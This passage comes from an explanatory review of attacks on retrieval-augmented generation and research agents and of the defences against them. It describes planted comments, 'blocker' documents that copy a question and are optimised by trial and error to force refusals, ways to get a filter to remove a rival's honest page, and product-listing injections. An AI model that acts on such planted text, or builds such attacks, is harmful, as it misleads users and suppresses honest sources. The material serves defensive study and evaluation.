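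Retrieving whole threads diluted the planted text but did not neutralise it. In that test, the researchers appended about 130 words to each of up to three threads per topic. The planted words made up at most about 4% of the retrieved text, but the invention still appeared in 30% to 53% of reports from runs that retrieved a changed thread.

Query-based tests would probably work poorly here because the thread ranked before the attacker added a comment, and it answers the query. The added comment is also on the same subject as the honest comments around it.

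Zhang and colleagues considered defences at three points. The simplest, which they tried on Co-STORM, was to block eight community sites. This stops attacks through those sites but leaves other pages that accept contributions open to attack. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. A language model's rating of the reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, as did a measure of source variety, from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers argue that the measures miss what community pages contribute, such as first-hand experience. That seems likely, but they did not ask readers.

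Perplexity filters on the retrieved text failed. Planted snippets were more predictable than genuine ones, so a filter against unpredictable text would remove the wrong snippets. The best of three perplexity measures reached an AUC of 0.675, where 0.5 is guessing.

A language model could screen each snippet, but the paper does not test this. It only calculates the cost and lists objections, such as the risk of discarding honest posts that mention brands. Search Engine Journal incorrectly reported in June 2026 that the researchers had tried it.

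The last defence looks for manipulation in the finished report. The average similarity between manipulated and clean reports on the same question was 0.86 to 0.89, while pairs of clean reports on different questions in the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80. Zhang and colleagues conclude that similarity cannot expose the attack. The comparison is weak evidence for this, since reports on the same question ought to be more alike. Comparing two clean runs of the same question would have been fairer. In practice, though, an operator would have no report known to be clean to use for comparison.

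### Counting the honest documents lost

Detectors' error rates can be hard to compare because papers count errors in different units. Choudhary and colleagues count a false positive whenever their attention-based filter removes anything from a clean set of results, and they report an average rate of 0.24. If each affected set of ten lost one passage, the filter would remove only 2.4% of honest passages. The damage to answers was modest because the remaining passages usually supported the same answer.

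*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports that its filter, RAGDefender, had no false positives and missed 3% of planted passages. One of the missed passages named the wrong county but had the tone and structure of an honest passage. An operator choosing between the two filters would need to run both on the same documents and count how often users lost a correct answer with each.

### What each check adds to the wait

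Counting query words in 50 candidate documents requires no model and no further search, so it should add very little delay. BiRD makes 20 extra searches per query, and private retrieval would make each search require more computation. Other defences call a language model several times. Gao and colleagues timed four defences from the query to the finished answer. The averages below cover all 27 combinations of question set, retriever and model.

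| Defence | Extra work | Average seconds per query | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiRD | Searches with each retrieved document | 5.1 | 3.0–8.5 |
| InstructRAG | Model explains how the documents support its answer | 5.3 | 3.9–6.2 |
| RobustRAG | Extracts and combines keywords | 22.5 | 7.8–48.5 |
| ReliabilityRAG | Model answers from each document, then compares answers | 26.4 | 8.9–59.9 |

BiRD was slower than InstructRAG in 12 of the 27 combinations, so extra searches are not always faster than extra work by the model. The table of timings does not include an undefended system, so it cannot be used to check the claim that BiRD adds 0.9 seconds. All nine of BiRD's times with Qwen2.5 are either 3.00 seconds or 3.00 plus an exact multiple of 0.61, which is odd for measured averages. The measurements should be repeated before anyone relies on them.

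For deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues counted model calls instead of seconds. Screening only community pages would add 1.4 to 5.3 calls per question, or 7% to 11% of the agent's usual number. Screening every page would add 33% to 61%. An operator can run these calls in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the bill. The delay from rewording the query is harder to avoid, because the main search cannot begin until the new wording is ready.

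### Answering unchecked or refusing

If a check times out or is inconclusive, the system can either refuse to answer or answer without protecting the user from manipulation.

Suppose a check fails on 1% of a million queries, and one query in a thousand is under attack. Of the 10,000 affected queries, 10 are attacked. Answering them all exposes 10 users to manipulation, while refusing them all denies an answer to 9,990 others. If every attack would succeed, refusing is better only if one manipulated answer does more harm than 999 missing ones. That could be true for a question about the required width of an escape stair, but is unlikely for a restaurant recommendation. The calculation changes if attackers can make the check fail, because more of the affected queries would then be attacked.

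Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, measured how much refusals can reduce availability, using 150 questions on British building regulations. With five planted passages per question, an undefended system gave the attacker's value for 22% of the questions. One defence compared each answer with the passages it cited and withheld the answer if they did not confirm it. Every configuration with this check refused 69% to 80% of the attacked questions, and accuracy without an attack fell by up to 74 percentage points.

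In the main experiment, the check never found a contradiction between a passage and an answer, and all the refusals came from the rule for answers it could not confirm. A system can therefore have a low attack success rate because it has mostly stopped answering.

A filter that admitted only documents on an approved list also prevented the attack and did much better on accuracy, with no measurable loss in its main configuration, although a variant lost 32 points. This filter needs no queries, but it would withhold the text of a genuine amendment that nobody had added to the list. Most of the wording of such amendments still reached the model in the experiment, through summaries the system had written while indexing, but planted text could reach the model the same way.

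Instead of returning nothing when a check fails, the system could show the retrieved documents without writing an answer, or answer only from approved sources.

### Jamming

Some attackers want the system to refuse to answer. For example, a business might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024; USENIX Security 2025). It takes one planted "blocker" document per question.

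The blocker begins with a copy of the question, which got it retrieved more than 97% of the time. The rest can be an instruction to reply that the context does not provide enough information, or 50 tokens that the attacker finds by trial and error. The attacker tries 32 replacements for one token, asks the system the question with each, and keeps whichever makes the reply most like a refusal. The attacker repeats this to improve the blocker, and does not need to know which models the system uses.

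With six open models from 2023 and 2024, blockers made by trial and error prevented answers to 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered. The same blockers worked at most 13% of the time on larger or commercial models. Blockers tailored to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on one to three of the ten questions tested. None of these results covers current models.

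Checks that need little compute should catch these blockers. The trial-and-error versions had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for legitimate documents. A keyword-density test would also detect the question copied at the start, whichever method produced the rest. Making a blocker took an average of 160 rounds, or roughly 5,000 queries to the target, which an operator might notice in its logs.

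Rewording the user's query also helped. The blocker was still usually retrieved, but it prevented answers to only 2% to 16% of the reworded questions. Without an attack, 5% to 14% of the reworded questions lost an answer that the original had received, while 6% to 10% gained one. In one case, the rewording program translated a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and the answering model treated it as a question about Passover.

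A strict answer check can cause a system to withhold answers, which is the aim of a jamming attack. In the building-regulations experiment, an attacker with this aim would have succeeded for most questions, though the system would have left many of those unanswered without an attack.

### Turning a filter against someone else's page

Jamming leaves the honest documents in the results and makes the model ignore them. An attacker might instead get a detector to remove them. None of the experiments described here examined this attack, so what follows is inferred from how the detection tests work.

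The honest review in the earlier echinacea example had an overlap of 0.69 with the query because it used "sinus infection" instead of "sinusitis". If the page accepts comments, a rival could post "Does this help with sinusitis?" to get it rejected, or a curious reader could ask the same question innocently. Either comment would give the page all four query terms and raise its overlap to 1, so a threshold of 0.95 would reject it.

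Other tests have similar weaknesses. A comment containing an instruction to language models could make a filter like *SearchInject*'s reject the page it appears on. Against BiRD, the attacker could publish several near-copies of a rival's page. A search with the original's text would return the copies, and the user's query would also retrieve many of them, so the original might look like part of a planted group.

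Two results make it plausible that attackers could deliberately trigger a filter, although nobody tried to in either study. Zhang and colleagues showed that agents rely on pages where outsiders can add text, and none of the agents they tested filtered the text within a page. *Counter-GEO-Bench* found that a filter can help a false claim by removing honest passages that contradict it.

To get a page filtered out by planting a comment on it, an attacker would need to know or guess which test the operator runs. Testing short passages separately would limit the damage, since the filter could discard the comment and keep the article above it. If the filter discarded the whole page, the owner might never find out. According to Search Engine Journal, no dashboard shows whether an AI answer cited a site or passed it over.

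### What a realistic pipeline already stops

Whether an added check is worth the loss of availability depends on how many attacks would succeed without it. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier tests of manipulated product listings often gave the listing directly to the language model. In a real system, the manipulation may stop the retriever from finding the listing.

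The experiments tested seven attacks on Amazon product data, using either BM25 or an embedding retriever. The retriever passed ten listings to a reranker, which passed five to the answering model, which recommended three. The attacked listing started in tenth place. The table compares two tests. The first kept the attacked listing among the ten retrieved, and the second re-indexed it and ran the full search. The figures are percentages of queries, averaged over the two retrievers.

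| Attack | Still retrieved after the edit | Recommended, retrieval fixed | Recommended, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to the model | 59.3 | 43.5 | 14.8 |
| Text refined by a search over possible prompts (TAP) | 88.3 | 56.8 | 40.3 |
| Imitation customer review | 92.3 | 55.0 | 46.8 |
| Imitation step-by-step reasoning | 94.8 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| Optimised strings of tokens (average of three attacks) | 74.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

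The full search reduced the average success rate of the seven attacks from 30.0% to 22.7%. It greatly weakened the fixed instruction, because that instruction diluted the listing's match with the query. It had little effect on the optimised strings, which had already failed when retrieval was fixed. An extra check aimed at optimised strings would therefore bring almost no benefit to an operator of this pipeline.

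The imitation reasoning attack did slightly better with the full search. Its text repeats the user's query several times, and retrievers rank such text higher. A keyword-density test might therefore help most against the strongest remaining attack while adding very little time. Yin and colleagues did not try one, and it could also flag honest product listings, which repeat search terms too.

Meta's Prompt Guard, an 86-million-parameter detector for planted instructions, caught most fixed instructions but almost no imitation reviews or reasoning. After further training on examples from 104 queries, it caught about 95% of attacked listings across the seven attacks. But when one listing in ten was attacked, 29% of its flags were false alarms, which means it flagged roughly 4% of clean listings. The share of flags that are false alarms would be higher if attacks were rarer. When a clean listing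 is removed, its seller loses a chance of a sale, though a shopper may not miss it among many similar ones.

A classifier of this kind can judge a listing without a query, so an operator could run it when the listing arrives and add no delay to answers. Its test attacks came from the same seven methods as its training examples, so it may do worse against new methods. The pipeline results are also narrow, because the same small model, Qwen3-8B, did both the reranking and the answering, and every attack edited an existing listing that already ranked fairly well. PoisonedRAG showed that retrieval gives much less protection against a new document built around a copied question.
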